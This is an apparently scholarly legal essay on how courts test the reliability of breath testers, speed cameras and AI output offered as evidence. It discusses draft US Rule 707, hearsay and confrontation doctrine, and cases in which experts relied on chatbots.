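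Draeger's contract still barred New Jersey from reverse-engineering the device, according to *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test*, a report from Seton Hall University's law school. In 2013, lawyers for the drivers complained that the state had not revised the software or built a searchable database of results as ordered. The New Jersey Supreme Court found the test reliable and the database adequate, Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013) reported. *State v. Cassidy* (2018) concerned a police sergeant accused of skipping a step in the six-monthly calibration, checking the temperature of the test solution with a certified thermometer. The court held that results obtained without this check were inadmissible, which cast doubt on more than 20,000 tests.

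Massachusetts had worse problems with the Alcotest. In 2015 the state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, ordered a hearing on the machine's source code, and the machine was found reliable. Other defendants challenged a newer model, the Alcotest 9510. In 2017 a judge found that model reliable too, but excluded about two years of results because the state office that calibrated the machines had no adequate written procedure. Defense lawyers then discovered that the office had withheld hundreds of records of failed calibrations. In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the Supreme Judicial Court barred prosecutors from using results from June 2011 to April 2019, which affected roughly 27,000 defendants.

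Calibration and upkeep thus turned out to be the right things to ask about, as the thermometer argument implies. But only the officials in charge of the machines had the answers, and in Massachusetts they withheld them. The people responsible for a machine may have a motive to hide a bad calibration, even though the machine itself has none.

### German speed cameras

German authorities do much of the testing before a device reaches the road. The Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), the national measurement institute, examines a sample of each new model in a procedure called type approval. *Lv 7/17* (2019), a judgment of the Saarland's constitutional court, describes the process for a laser device called the Traffistar S350. PTB staff ran it for several hundred hours at different temperatures, humidity levels and speeds, and under electromagnetic interference. They checked 21,121 measurements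 against reference equipment. Officials also calibrate the individual units that police use.

German courts treat readings from approved speed-measuring devices as the product of a "standardized measurement procedure", in which rules fix the conditions of use and the steps of the measurement so that the same circumstances should give the same result. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2020), the German parliament's research service, add that the police must follow the approval and the manufacturer's manual, including during the tests they run beforehand. If they do, a judge need only state the method, the speed and the tolerance deducted for possible error, usually 3 km/h, or 3 percent above 100 km/h. The judge has to look further only if the driver points to concrete signs of a faulty measurement.

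That puts the driver in much the same position as Seema Misra, who needed records to show why she should be given records. In November 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court decided the case of a driver accused of exceeding a 120 km/h limit by 30 km/h (2 BvR 1616/18). He had asked for material including the raw measurement data and the device's manual and maintenance history. As Fromm's *Scope of the right of access to the files* (2021) explains, the lower courts refused, partly because some of the material was not in the case file. The Constitutional Court approved the simplified procedure but set aside the conviction. It held that a fair trial requires access to relevant information that the authorities have, even outside the file, and that a driver need not show signs of malfunction before asking for it.

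To use this right, the driver must ask in good time, name the information specifically, and show that it is connected to the alleged offense and relevant to the defense. Fromm, who defends drivers, wrote five months after the ruling that local courts were still regularly resisting such requests.

The decision also left open what happens when the data no longer exist, a question the Saarland court had answered in 2019 in the case of a man fined 100 euros. Earlier software on the Traffistar S350 had saved the time and position of the first and last measured points, which outside experts used to estimate the speed again. A newer version saved only the positions. PTB defended the change, arguing that an estimate from two points was scientifically useless because the device itself made up to a hundred or more speed measurements of each vehicle and compared them. It had argued against such after-the-fact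 checks for years, in papers such as *Wie verlässlich ist der nachträgliche Schätzwert („Plausibilisierung“) bei der amtlichen Geschwindigkeitsüberwachung?* (2017).

Two other experts told the court that a full set of raw data would be much more useful. With data from enough measurements, they could build their own model of the device and spot irregularities, even if the manufacturer kept its algorithm secret. Testing the device later would not help, because nobody could recreate that day's traffic and weather. The Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes accepted that errors were extremely rare and that PTB's work was careful. It still held that the reading was unusable, because the driver had objected to the missing data and storing them would have been easy. The judges compared the raw data to a blood or DNA sample, which nobody would think of destroying right after the analysis because the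 laboratory is usually right.

This decision binds only courts in the Saarland, and other German courts have almost unanimously rejected it. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint from another driver, who had been measured by a device that kept no raw data (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *2 BvR 1167/20*, 2023). It reasoned that a right to see existing information does not by itself oblige the state to create or keep more of it, and that the driver had not properly argued for extending that right. In March 2025, the constitutional court of North Rhine-Westphalia dismissed a complaint about the Traffistar S350 as inadmissible (Verfassungsgerichtshof NRW, 2025).

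Doubts about the Leivtec XV3, the device in the 2023 case, arose in 2019. The manufacturer revised the instructions, but when outside experts compared the device with independent equipment, it still exceeded the permitted error, mostly to drivers' disadvantage, according to Autohub's *pace measurements still not correct*. PTB then ran long tests and, by May 2021, had documented some impermissible errors in drivers' favor. In August 2021, Bavaria's highest ordinary court ruled that, for the time being, XV3 measurements no longer counted as standardized, a decision listed on Gesetze Bayern, the state's legal database. Courts in Stuttgart, Celle and Oldenburg had already ruled the same way.

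The driver in the 2023 case had lost at trial in January 2020, before those tests. His lawyer argued that experts could have noticed the errors earlier from raw data, which is plausible but unproven. The comparison with independent equipment exposed the errors. A device with official approval and a valid calibration had measured wrongly, and people outside the approval system discovered it.

### Where the analogy fails

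The distinction between an instrument and an AI system depends more on what the system does and how often it changes than on whether it contains software, since breath testers and speed cameras already contain a lot of it.

Approval covers a particular version. New Jersey's change from one Alcotest version to another doubled the tolerance, and that was a small program with one job. A company that offers face search online may replace its model several times a year. The police may also add photographs to the database, so the same frame from the shop video could produce a different name next month with no change to the software. Vendors can freeze a version for police use, and courts could insist on it, but the database would need to be frozen or logged too.

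AI outputs are harder to test when the questions are open-ended. A breath tester measures one thing, and the operator can check it just beforehand with a solution of known strength. A chatbot will answer almost anything, and no laboratory can test every question in advance. It may also answer the same question differently on two occasions, or when the wording changes slightly, which is hard to reconcile with the German requirement that equal conditions give equal results. An AI tool that infers from a seized phone who is close to whom has a narrower task, but investigators usually have no independent record of those relationships to check it against.

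The kind of error also changes. A speed camera that is slightly off reports 93 km/h instead of 91, and a judge can deduct 3 km/h to be safe. A face search that errs returns the wrong person, and no deduction can correct that, so the court needs to know what share of searches go wrong under similar conditions.

Some systems add detail that no sensor recorded, which was the difficulty in *State v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in King County, Washington. Joshua Puloka, charged over a shooting that killed three people outside a bar, claimed self-defense. His lawyers offered a bystander's phone video of part of the event, which a video specialist had enhanced with an AI program from Topaz Labs that makes blurred, low-resolution footage look sharp.

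Ordinary enhancement brightens a picture or fills the gaps between recorded pixels by averaging their neighbors. The AI program instead filled in the picture using what it had learned from other videos about how sharp footage tends to look. The enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, so about fifteen of every sixteen came from the software. The prosecution's forensic video analyst said that the program had removed some information and added other material. The defense's specialist did not know what videos the developers had used for training. Judge Leroy McCullough found that the program used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown" and excluded the enhanced version, leaving the original available.

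McCullough applied the *Frye* test, which Washington uses for novel scientific evidence, instead of asking whether the program was in good working order. The test requires that the relevant experts generally accept a method, and forensic video analysts did not accept this one. Asking about working order would have missed the problem, because the program was working as designed. It was built to produce a convincing picture, which may not be an accurate record of the event.

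The line will be harder to draw in later cases. Puloka's jury could watch the original, but many phones now merge several exposures and sharpen the result before they save anything, and some use AI models to do it. The enhanced picture may then be the only one. In England, the Ministry of Justice has proposed distinguishing devices that record from software that generates, but such a phone would fit both categories.

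### What approval rewards

Type approval encourages manufacturers to build products with limited, well-defined functions. The company has to state what the device measures and under what conditions, keep the version stable, and show that errors stay within a published limit. In return, courts accept thousands of readings without argument. Drug regulators make a similar bargain when they accept an AI tool's output for one stated use. Under such a regime, a face-search vendor would have to state the lowest image quality and the minimum match score at which its error rates hold. Of the properties that matter here, this approach most improves how reliably a tool performs its stated function.

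Approval does less for inspection, because an official examines the system once, on everyone's behalf. A manufacturer must show PTB the detailed design, which PTB must by law keep confidential, as it noted in a paper on the XV3 (PTB 2018). Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to open their designs fully to the institute, but it leaves a driver's expert with little to study besides the output. Approval also depends on the examiner anticipating the conditions that later cause problems. And if every change needs fresh approval, a manufacturer has a reason to put off small corrections.

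The German rule on raw data adds a perverse incentive. A driver may ask to see any data the police have about a measurement, but outside the Saarland nobody has to produce data that the device discards. Software that saves less therefore benefits both a manufacturer that wants fewer challenges to its readings and a police force that wants fewer hearings. PTB had a scientific reason for supporting the change to the Traffistar, and nothing in the judgment suggests bad faith, but the effect on the driver is the same. The authorities could easily remove the incentive by making storage a condition of approval. For the face search, the stored data would have to include a record of what was in the database that day, as well as the logs that a certificate already encourages.

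## AI output as expert opinion: the US draft Rule 707

A human face examiner who testified that the defendant is the man in a shop video would have to pass the Rule 702 test. If the officer who ran a face search instead reads out the name and score the software returned, the jury hears much the same conclusion, but the judge may require little more than proof that the printout is genuine.

Courts screen experts because laypeople cannot easily tell whether a specialized inference is sound, and an expert's credentials may lead them to trust a bad one. Software that compares, infers or predicts makes the same kind of inference, and jurors are no better placed to check it. If a software output serves the same purpose at trial as an expert's opinion, whoever offers it should have to prove the same things. Otherwise a party with a weak method has a reason to present the output without an expert.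 The note accompanying proposed federal Rule 707 says "it cannot be that a proponent can evade the reliability requirements" by offering the output directly or through a lay witness. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707* also backs the rule on the ground that AI outputs often function like expert testimony.

Jeffrey Bellin, an evidence scholar at Vanderbilt, sees the same gap. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he thinks American evidence rules mostly cope with AI, because experts who testify must already show that their AI tools are reliable. But no rule directly stops a police officer from telling the jury that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it. A judge could still exclude that testimony as unfairly prejudicial, though the judge would have no set standard for deciding whether the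 tool was reliable.

The comparison with experts is imperfect because Rule 702 begins with a witness who is qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, and software has no qualifications in that sense. The drafters of Rule 707 therefore borrowed only the four conditions that come next in Rule 702. A submission in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules packet for a January 2026 hearing objected even to that, arguing that judges should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that suit models and algorithms. The translation is possible for the face search, but it takes some work.

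### The Rule 702 test, condition by condition

For most of the twentieth century, many American courts relied on the *Frye* test of general acceptance, which the judge in the *Puloka* video case applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court held that federal judges must assess reliability themselves. It suggested that they consider whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this duty to testimony from engineers and other non-scientific experts. Rule-makers added the reliability requirements to Rule 702 in 2000.

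Under Rule 702(a), specialized knowledge must help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact. A face search can look through a million photographs, which no juror could do. But the jurors can compare the video with the defendant themselves, and the score of 0.91 helps them only if someone can explain what it means. Without an explanation, many would probably read it as a 91 percent chance that he is the robber.

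Rule 702(b) requires "sufficient facts or data". For the search, the data include the frame, and a face that fills only a few dozen pixels may be too little to work with. They also include the photographs in the database and those the developer used to train the software. In 2019 tests, the US standards agency NIST found that many face-recognition algorithms produced false matches far more often for some demographic groups than for others, so data that are sufficient for one suspect may be insufficient for another.

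Rule 702(c) covers the method, and here a prosecutor can easily present the wrong error rate. Vendors often report a false match rate: the share of comparisons between two different people that score above a chosen threshold. Call it f, and let N be the number of photographs in the database. If the robber's photograph is not there, and errors occur independently, the chance that at least one innocent person scores above the threshold is

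1 − (1 − f)^N

If the false match rate f is one in a million, the chance of at least one false match is about 39 percent in a search of 500,000 photographs and over 99 percent in a search of five million. These figures are less exact for real databases, because relatives resemble each other and some faces attract false matches, but the chance of a false match still rises with size. The same software, at the same threshold, can therefore be reliable for unlocking a phone but unreliable for identifying a robber from a large database. A rate measured on pairs of photographs is little guide to the reliability of a search without the size of the database.

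The remaining condition, Rule 702(d), concerns how the method was applied in this case. The judge would want to know who chose and cropped the frame, whether anyone sharpened it first, which version of the software ran, and whether the image met the vendor's minimum quality standard. The conclusion also has to stay within what the method supports. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. The search may support the conclusion that the defendant's photograph resembled the frame more closely than any other in the database, but it cannot by itself support the conclusion that he was in the shop.

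The officer who ran the program can say how he cropped the frame and perhaps which program he used, but he can't testify about its training data or error rates. An expert with a good validation study might satisfy the judge on every point, or might persuade her to admit the match only as evidence of a resemblance.

### How the text changed

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules approved a first version of Rule 707 in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025) reported that the committee's parent body, the Standing Committee, voted on June 10 to publish it after leaders of the evidence panel said they would benefit from outside views, including those of the tech industry. The two-sentence text came out that August. Under the first sentence, when "machine-generated evidence is offered without an expert witness" and "would be subject ...",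 a court could admit it only if it satisfied Rule 702(a) to (d). The second sentence exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

The second half of that trigger can be hard to apply. The committee gives face recognition as an example of what the draft rule should cover. A prosecutor might argue that the software does nothing more than a person who knows the defendant well, who can often identify him in a video as an ordinary witness under the separate rule on lay opinion. That argument is weak, because the software compares strangers' faces by a technical method that no friend uses. Other outputs will be harder to place, such as a chatbot's summary of a long message thread, which a careful layperson could have written.

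The committee had received no public comments on the draft rule when it met on November 5, 2025, according to the minutes in its agenda book (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Five witnesses appeared at the first hearing on January 15, 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) described the lawyers there as skeptical. The legal news site Above the Law remarked that plaintiffs' class-action lawyers and in-house corporate counsel, who rarely agree, had both objected. Thirteen more witnesses spoke on January 29. Overley (2026), in *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It*, called this the most extensive opposition yet but thought its constructive tone might improve the rule's chances.

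The committee received 59 written comments by the February 16 deadline. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it. The even split is only a rough guide to opinion because the objections differed. Some people thought any rule premature, others wanted a stricter one, and most thought "machine-generated" too broad. Read literally, the phrase could cover emails and faxes, and it was unclear how simple a scientific instrument had to be to be exempt. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported that Andrea Roth, the Berkeley evidence scholar, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead.

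The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, then prepared three redrafts, which differed mainly in how far they required an expert. On May 7, 2026, the members preferred the one that ordinarily requires an expert but allows exceptions. It is considerably longer than the published text.

| | Published, August 2025 | Preferred, May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" | "A product of artificial intelligence" |
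| Definition | None | A machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by people |
| Test | Cross-reference to Rule 702(a) to (d) | The same four conditions, written out |
| Expert to lay the foundation | No provision | Ordinarily required; "other proof" in "exceptional circumstances" |
| Notice to the other side | Only in the accompanying note | Reasonable notice, as a condition of admission |
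| Exempt | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts a court may accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps |

Some commenters had asked for separate standards for machines. The committee kept the Rule 702 conditions because a separate test would apply one set of rules to an AI output when an expert presents it and another when no expert does. That is a good reason, because a party could otherwise choose between the two sets by deciding whether to call an expert.

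All members agreed that a text this different would need another round of public comment, but they decided to show the draft to technologists and practicing lawyers first, as suggested by Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee. Rule 707 was therefore on the agenda for the Standing Committee's June 3 and 4 meeting only as an information item.

The next meeting took place in Boston on October 15, according to the notice summarized in PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). The plan was to hear two panels in the morning, one of AI experts and one of criminal and civil litigators, and to discuss them in the afternoon. A day later, IBTimes UK still described judges as considering changes to the evidence rules. Law360 reports that officials are close to shelving the AI project because of the burden it would place on litigators, the slow pace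 of rulemaking and disagreement about how to define AI.

Bellin's abstract, posted on the day of the Boston meeting, describes the proposal as having failed to survive public comment. That is accurate for the text published in 2025. The longer version was still a working draft, and it would take years to become a rule even if the committee revives it. Furman told members in May that a rule published in the summer of 2026 could not take effect before December 1, 2028. On the same timetable, a rule published in the summer of 2027 could not take effect until the end of 2029.

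### What the judge would examine

Rule 702 does not mention training data or software versions. The draft note covers them in a list of things a judge would usually look at. That list may be useful whether or not the rule passes, because judges can already ask the same questions.

It begins with inputs, including whether the training data represent the population involved in the case. For the face search, the prosecutor would have to ask the vendor whose photographs it had trained the system on. If the vendor had kept no record, its police customers would discover the problem in court.

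The judge would also consider whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to those of the case. A study of passport photographs would do little to validate the process for a frame from a ceiling camera. The drafters name "function creep", the use of a process for purposes its makers did not intend, as one of the main dangers of AI evidence. The rule would give a developer a reason to state its system's function precisely and to test the system on the images its customers use. It may also tempt a cautious vendor to state that the system is only for generating leads, which would protect the vendor's reputation but leave the prosecutor without support for using the output as evidence.

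Another item covers what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. Most German courts have left in place an incentive to discard raw data, because a speed camera that does so is harder to challenge. The draft would work against that incentive, since an American judge following the note could count missing data against the party offering the result.

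The next item on the list is whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent can get access to it, for example through research licenses. This item is the most likely to change how vendors behave, because a company can validate a system with its own studies but has to let outsiders examine it to provide independent access. The drafters added that licenses must be "meaningfully available", presumably to exclude terms so expensive or restrictive that no researcher could accept them.

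Finally, the opponent should have enough information about how and why the process works, including whatever a human expert would have had to disclose. For the software, the nearest equivalents would be the full candidate list, the settings, the threshold and the error rates behind it. This information would help the man the search named more than any of the earlier points, but only if the prosecutor offers the match as evidence. Draft Rule 707 does not apply if the police use the match only to find him and then build the case on a witness and some clothing.

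All five items appear in the committee note, not in the rule. Judges usually follow committee notes but are not bound by them, and the drafters present the items as things to consider. If a vendor refused every research license, its customers would have a weaker case for admitting the evidence, but a court could still admit it.

The drafters are stricter about systems that nobody can explain, and say the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown a reliable method. But a modern neural network is not automatically excluded, because an expert may show reliability by describing how developers trained the system and producing validation studies with a low error rate. Proof that satisfies Rule 707 would also satisfy the accuracy requirement in Rule 901(b)(9), but proof that satisfies only Rule 901(b)(9) would not be enough for Rule 707. A certificate would still show that the printout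 is genuine, but the prosecutor would also have to prove that the method is reliable.

### Should someone always have to testify?

The published text drew opposition from an unusual mix of critics. People who distrusted AI evidence feared that a rule about offering it "without an expert witness" would show litigants how to do so. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-free-enterprise law firm and policy center, praised the rule's goals but predicted that it would bring more unreliable evidence into trials. Its lawyer Zac Morgan said that Rule 707, like some of the technology it covered, was "not ready for primetime".

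Roth answered this in a letter to the committee on February 16. She wrote that the rule would not open a new route because "the status quo already allows this". Her example at the May meeting was phone-analysis software that decides who a suspect's key contacts are. A judge may now admit that conclusion through a lay witness without applying the Rule 702 test. She is right about the law, and it is hard to see how adding a requirement of proof could make unreliable output easier to admit. The foundation's prediction would have to rest on the rule prompting lawyers to offer AI output on its own when they had never thought of doing so. The drafters seem to have taken this possibility seriously, since their revised note disclaims any wish to encourage AI evidence in place of live experts.

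Capra's three redrafts each answer the worry differently:

- An expert must establish reliability before the judge admits the output, with no exceptions, but need not testify to the jury.
- An expert must ordinarily establish reliability, but in exceptional circumstances the judge may rely on other proof, such as convincing validation studies.
- An expert must establish reliability and must also testify at trial, where the other side can cross-examine.

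Those who want an expert every time argue that reliability is a judgment about a particular use. A study can measure how often a system errs on a thousand test images, but somebody has to judge whether the shop video is like those images. Under Rule 702, a study completed last year can support the method, but it can hardly show that the police applied the method properly last month. This is probably their best argument, and a proponent relying on the exception would have to answer it with logs, or with test conditions that plainly match the case.

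Opponents of an absolute requirement reply that it would exclude good evidence when no expert is available to testify. Capra expects that some tools will become well enough tested that an expert adds nothing, and some commenters imagine AI that can validate itself. A police force can send an expert from trial to trial, but a tenant who needs a machine translation of her landlord's messages may not be able to afford one. The committee's compromise would let her use the translation without an expert, but only in "exceptional circumstances", and a tight budget may not qualify. Roth suggested that judges should be able to excuse late notice for good cause, because a defendant may not know before trial that an expert will be necessary.

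The preferred draft is also less demanding than it looks. It requires the proponent to "provide" an expert, and Roth reads that word as allowing a written statement, as judges already do in some hearings on expert evidence. Once the judge is satisfied, the proponent may show the output to the jury without an expert present. The drafters acknowledge that this is a weakness, since an opponent can cross-examine a human expert but not a program. They suggest that the opponent could call its own expert, introduce contrary data, or show that the system has given inconsistent answers, much as a lawyer may attack an absent speaker's credibility. They also want judges to consider telling jurors that machine output can be wrong and should not be trusted merely because a machine produced it.

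These suggestions shift work to the opponent. The man in the robbery case would have to find and pay an expert, or ask the court to pay for one, to make points he could have drawn from the prosecution's witness. LCJ, the group that speaks for corporate defendants, has raised the same concern. Requiring the expert to appear at trial would resolve it, though Furman told the committee in May that such a version would effectively merge Rule 707 into Rule 702. His objection is more a complaint about drafting than a reason to reject the idea. If the drafters believe that AI output does an expert's work, a short rule requiring an expert would be easier to follow.

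The Justice Department opposes Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, argued that judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. Judges do have that power, but Rule 611 sets no reliability standard, and a defendant whose judge chose not to require an expert would have little basis for appeal.

### Experts who rely on AI

Calling an expert does not solve the problem, because experts also use AI. Rule 702 clearly applies to them, and its conditions cover both the expert and the tool. Courts have already dealt with several such cases.

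An extreme example arose in 2023 in the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency lender Celsius. A witness on the value of the company's token submitted a 172-page report that an AI system had generated on his instructions in 72 hours. He estimated that a person would have needed more than a thousand hours. Judge Martin Glenn excluded the report as unreliable. It contained repeated passages and mistakes, and the witness could not give the usual assurances about the method because he had not done the analysis himself.

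*Matter of Weber* (2024) is more instructive because the expert had used AI only to check his work. The case, in the Surrogate's Court of Saratoga County, New York, concerned a family trust that owned property in the Bahamas. The beneficiary claimed that the trustee should have sold the property years earlier, and his expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the money would have earned if the trustee had invested it. Ranson had cross-checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. He could not remember what he had typed or say which sources Copilot had used or how it had reached its answer.

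Judge Jonathan Schopf tried the tool himself. He asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021, and he put the same question three times:

| Run | Copilot's answer |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | $949,070.97 |
| 2 | $948,209.63 |
| 3 | A little more than $951,000 |

The answers differ by about 0.3 percent, which would rarely change the outcome of a trust dispute. But a spreadsheet would return the single correct answer every time. Schopf concluded that the variation cast doubt on using Copilot to produce evidence. He also asked the chatbot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and it replied that experts should verify them first. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the court should hold a *Frye* hearing before admitting it, since New York state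 courts still use that test.

His experiment measured consistency, which is easy for a judge to check but is only part of reliability. A face search run three times against an unchanged database may return the same wrong man each time. The three runs also did not show which answer, if any, was right. To find that out, someone would have had to work from the fund's published returns. Asking the chatbot about its own reliability added almost nothing, because its reply was generated text and not the result of a test. Chatbots now often write and run a short program for calculations like this one, so a repeat of the experiment might well produce three identical figures.

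Better arithmetic would not have saved Ranson's evidence, though. Without his prompt, nobody could repeat what he had done, and the opposing lawyer could question him only about how confident he was. The draft note's item on records covers this defect, which an expert can avoid by saving the conversation.

Some failures are harder to foresee because the expert uses AI as a writing aid. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), Minnesota defended its law against election deepfakes with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. Hancock had used GPT-4o while drafting, and the declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for another. Judge Laura Provinzino excluded it because the false citations had damaged his credibility, although nobody doubted his knowledge of the subject. She also declined to let the state file a corrected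 version.

An expert who has used a chatbot may still be allowed to testify. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a case about a tool whose head had come off its handle, a federal judge in New York allowed an expert to testify although he had asked ChatGPT about the design. The expert had already written his report, from decades of experience, and used the chatbot afterwards to check his conclusions. The judge could assess the opinion without relying on the chatbot. The expert in *Weber* also described the AI as a check, but he could not show what the check had consisted of.

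This separation will be harder to make when the tool does most of the analysis. A fingerprint examiner may know a great deal about fingerprints and very little about the program that picked out the candidate print. Rule 703 allows experts to rely on inadmissible material if others in their field would reasonably rely on it. A program could meet that condition because it is widely used, even if no one has tested it on prints as smudged as the ones in the case. Draft Rule 707 would not help, because it applies only when no expert testifies. The judge would have to insist under Rule 702 that the examiner show that the program is reliable, as well as her own judgment. An examiner who can only repeat the program's output is in much the same position as the officer with the printout.

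## AI output as a statement that someone must answer for

A fingerprint examiner who relies on a program still has to testify and answer questions. But if a robbery victim tells the jury that she uploaded the shop video to ChatGPT and it identified the defendant, no one answers for that identification. Jeffrey Bellin proposes to close this gap by changing the definition of hearsay, according to the abstract of his forthcoming Harvard Law Review article, posted on Legal Theory Blog.

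Bellin starts from the rule that courts generally refuse to let a witness repeat what someone else told her. Other people are, in his phrase, "the most complex machines of all". Under the federal rules only a person can make a statement, so appeals courts have held that machine output is not hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition to statements by AI. The victim could then repeat ChatGPT's conclusion only if the prosecutor found a hearsay exception that covered it, and the same would apply to the officer with the face match.

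### How the exceptions would sort AI outputs

Bellin does not want to keep out everything an AI system produces. The federal rules contain nearly thirty exceptions, each resting on some reason to trust a speaker who is not in court, and he calls this framework "surprisingly well-suited" to separating good AI evidence from bad. If judges applied the exceptions to machines as they stand, the results might look like this:

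| AI output | Exception a party might try | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bank's software flags a payment as unusual, as it does every day | Business records | Admitted, unless the other side shows the system is untrustworthy |
| A car's software logs "pedestrian ahead" as the driver brakes | Present sense impression, for remarks made during an event | Admitted |
| Police software names a face in the shop video | Business or public records | Probably excluded, because police ran the search to build a case |
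| ChatGPT tells a victim who robbed her | None of the specific exceptions | Excluded |

The results are sensible for the bank and the two robbery examples, but more doubtful for the car. Courts trust a remark made during an event because the speaker had no time to forget or invent anything, but speed doesn't stop software from mistaking a shadow for a pedestrian. Pace University's advocacy blog notes that the hearsay rules were designed for human speech and may need to change. Some exceptions, such as the one for people too shaken by an event to lie about it, make no sense for a program.

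Judges would often have to decide whether to admit AI output under Rule 807, the residual exception to the hearsay rule. It lets a judge admit a statement that has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, given the circumstances and any corroboration, and that proves the point better than other evidence the proponent could reasonably get. Under the second condition, which the Rule 702 test lacks, the prosecutor would have to call a trained examiner instead of relying on the printout if the police could have asked one to compare the faces. But corroboration is a weak safeguard if, as Roth warns, the face match helped to produce the corroborating evidence. Rule 807 also doesn't list data, methods and error rates as things to consider, so a judge could admit the face match without learning how often the software names the wrong person.

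The federal committee preferred to model its draft on expert testimony rather than hearsay law. Hearsay law's remedy is cross-examination, which the committee thought a machine could not undergo. Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot can answer questions, as the judge in *Matter of Weber* found when he questioned Copilot, but its replies are newly generated text, not a recollection of how it reached the earlier answer. The vendor may also have replaced the model by the time of trial.

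Bellin's approach can survive this objection, because the exceptions already admit the words of people who will never be cross-examined. In *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth lists absent human speakers alongside machines as sources that American courts scrutinize too little. The more serious difficulty is that most exceptions were written to catch lying, forgetting and careless speech. They rarely address training data or an overly large database, which are the likelier causes of a false match.

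A party can also avoid the hearsay rule by offering a statement for some purpose other than its truth. For example, an officer might testify that the police began investigating the defendant because a face search had identified him, and the prosecutor would say that the officer was only explaining the investigation. Judges often, but not always, limit such testimony because jurors will struggle not to infer that the search identified the right person.

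Finally, rule-makers would still have to define AI, which the drafters of Rule 707 have already found difficult. Bellin's rule would cover the GPS tack in *Lizarraga-Tirado*, for example, only if mapping software counts as AI.

### The English rule on what people feed the machine

In English criminal courts, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 defines a statement as a representation of fact or opinion made by a person, so a machine's output is not hearsay. If the accuracy of a machine's representation of fact depends on information that a person supplied, directly or indirectly, section 129 requires the party offering it to prove that the information was accurate.

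This approach suits a machine that only does arithmetic, because its answer is right if the figures and the arithmetic are right. In *R v Wood* (1982), prosecutors wanted to prove that metal found with the defendant had come from a stolen consignment. Chemists measured the metal's composition, and a computer did the arithmetic. The Court of Appeal admitted the result because the chemists testified about their figures, and it regarded the computer as a calculator that added no knowledge.

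A face search is different. People supplied the video frame and the names attached to the photographs in the database. A prosecutor could prove both accurate in a few minutes, but the court would still learn nothing about false matches.

Section 129 is harder to apply to a chatbot. Much of what a chatbot asserts depends indirectly on text that strangers wrote and a company used for training, and no prosecutor could prove all of that text accurate. If a court read "indirectly" literally, the section would exclude nearly everything a chatbot asserts as fact. If the court looked only at the prompt, the prosecutor would have to prove only that what the user typed was accurate. Section 129 also covers only representations of fact, while the Act's definition of a person's statement covers fact or opinion. A defense lawyer who objected that ChatGPT's identification of the robber was only an opinion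 might therefore take it outside section 129 altogether.

Who supplied the content also matters in America. Internetcases suggests testing how much of an output is repackaged content, which would stop a litigant from having a chatbot rewrite a friend's account and offering the result as machine output.

Shilun Zhou, a doctoral candidate, addresses chatbot opinions in an article published online in December 2025, which starts from the British government's call for evidence. Most writers who reject such opinions do so because nobody can cross-examine a chatbot. According to the abstract in HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026), Zhou instead argues that judges should not accept them directly as testimony because a chatbot has no moral motivation, so a judge has no justification for believing it as one believes a witness. Zhou draws on virtue jurisprudence,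 which judges legal decisions partly by the character behind them, and thinks the approach would suit China, where Confucian ethics also stresses moral responsibility and the law of proof leans heavily toward the objective.

Zhou's reason would still apply if chatbots became good at answering a judge's questions, while the cross-examination argument might not. But Zhou's argument shows only that a chatbot is not a witness. People rely on thermometers without thinking they have good motives, so a court could accept the argument and still admit a well-tested output as something other than testimony.

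### Whom can a defendant confront?

In American criminal trials, both the hearsay rule and the Sixth Amendment can exclude statements by people who do not testify. The Sixth Amendment gives the accused a right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), this right has covered testimonial statements, broadly those made mainly to prove something in a later prosecution. Three Supreme Court decisions have applied it to laboratory evidence.

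In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used sworn certificates from state analysts to prove that seized bags contained cocaine. The Court held that the analysts were witnesses who had to appear, and rejected the argument that neutral scientific testing should be an exception. But it suggested that routine equipment-maintenance records might be exempt.

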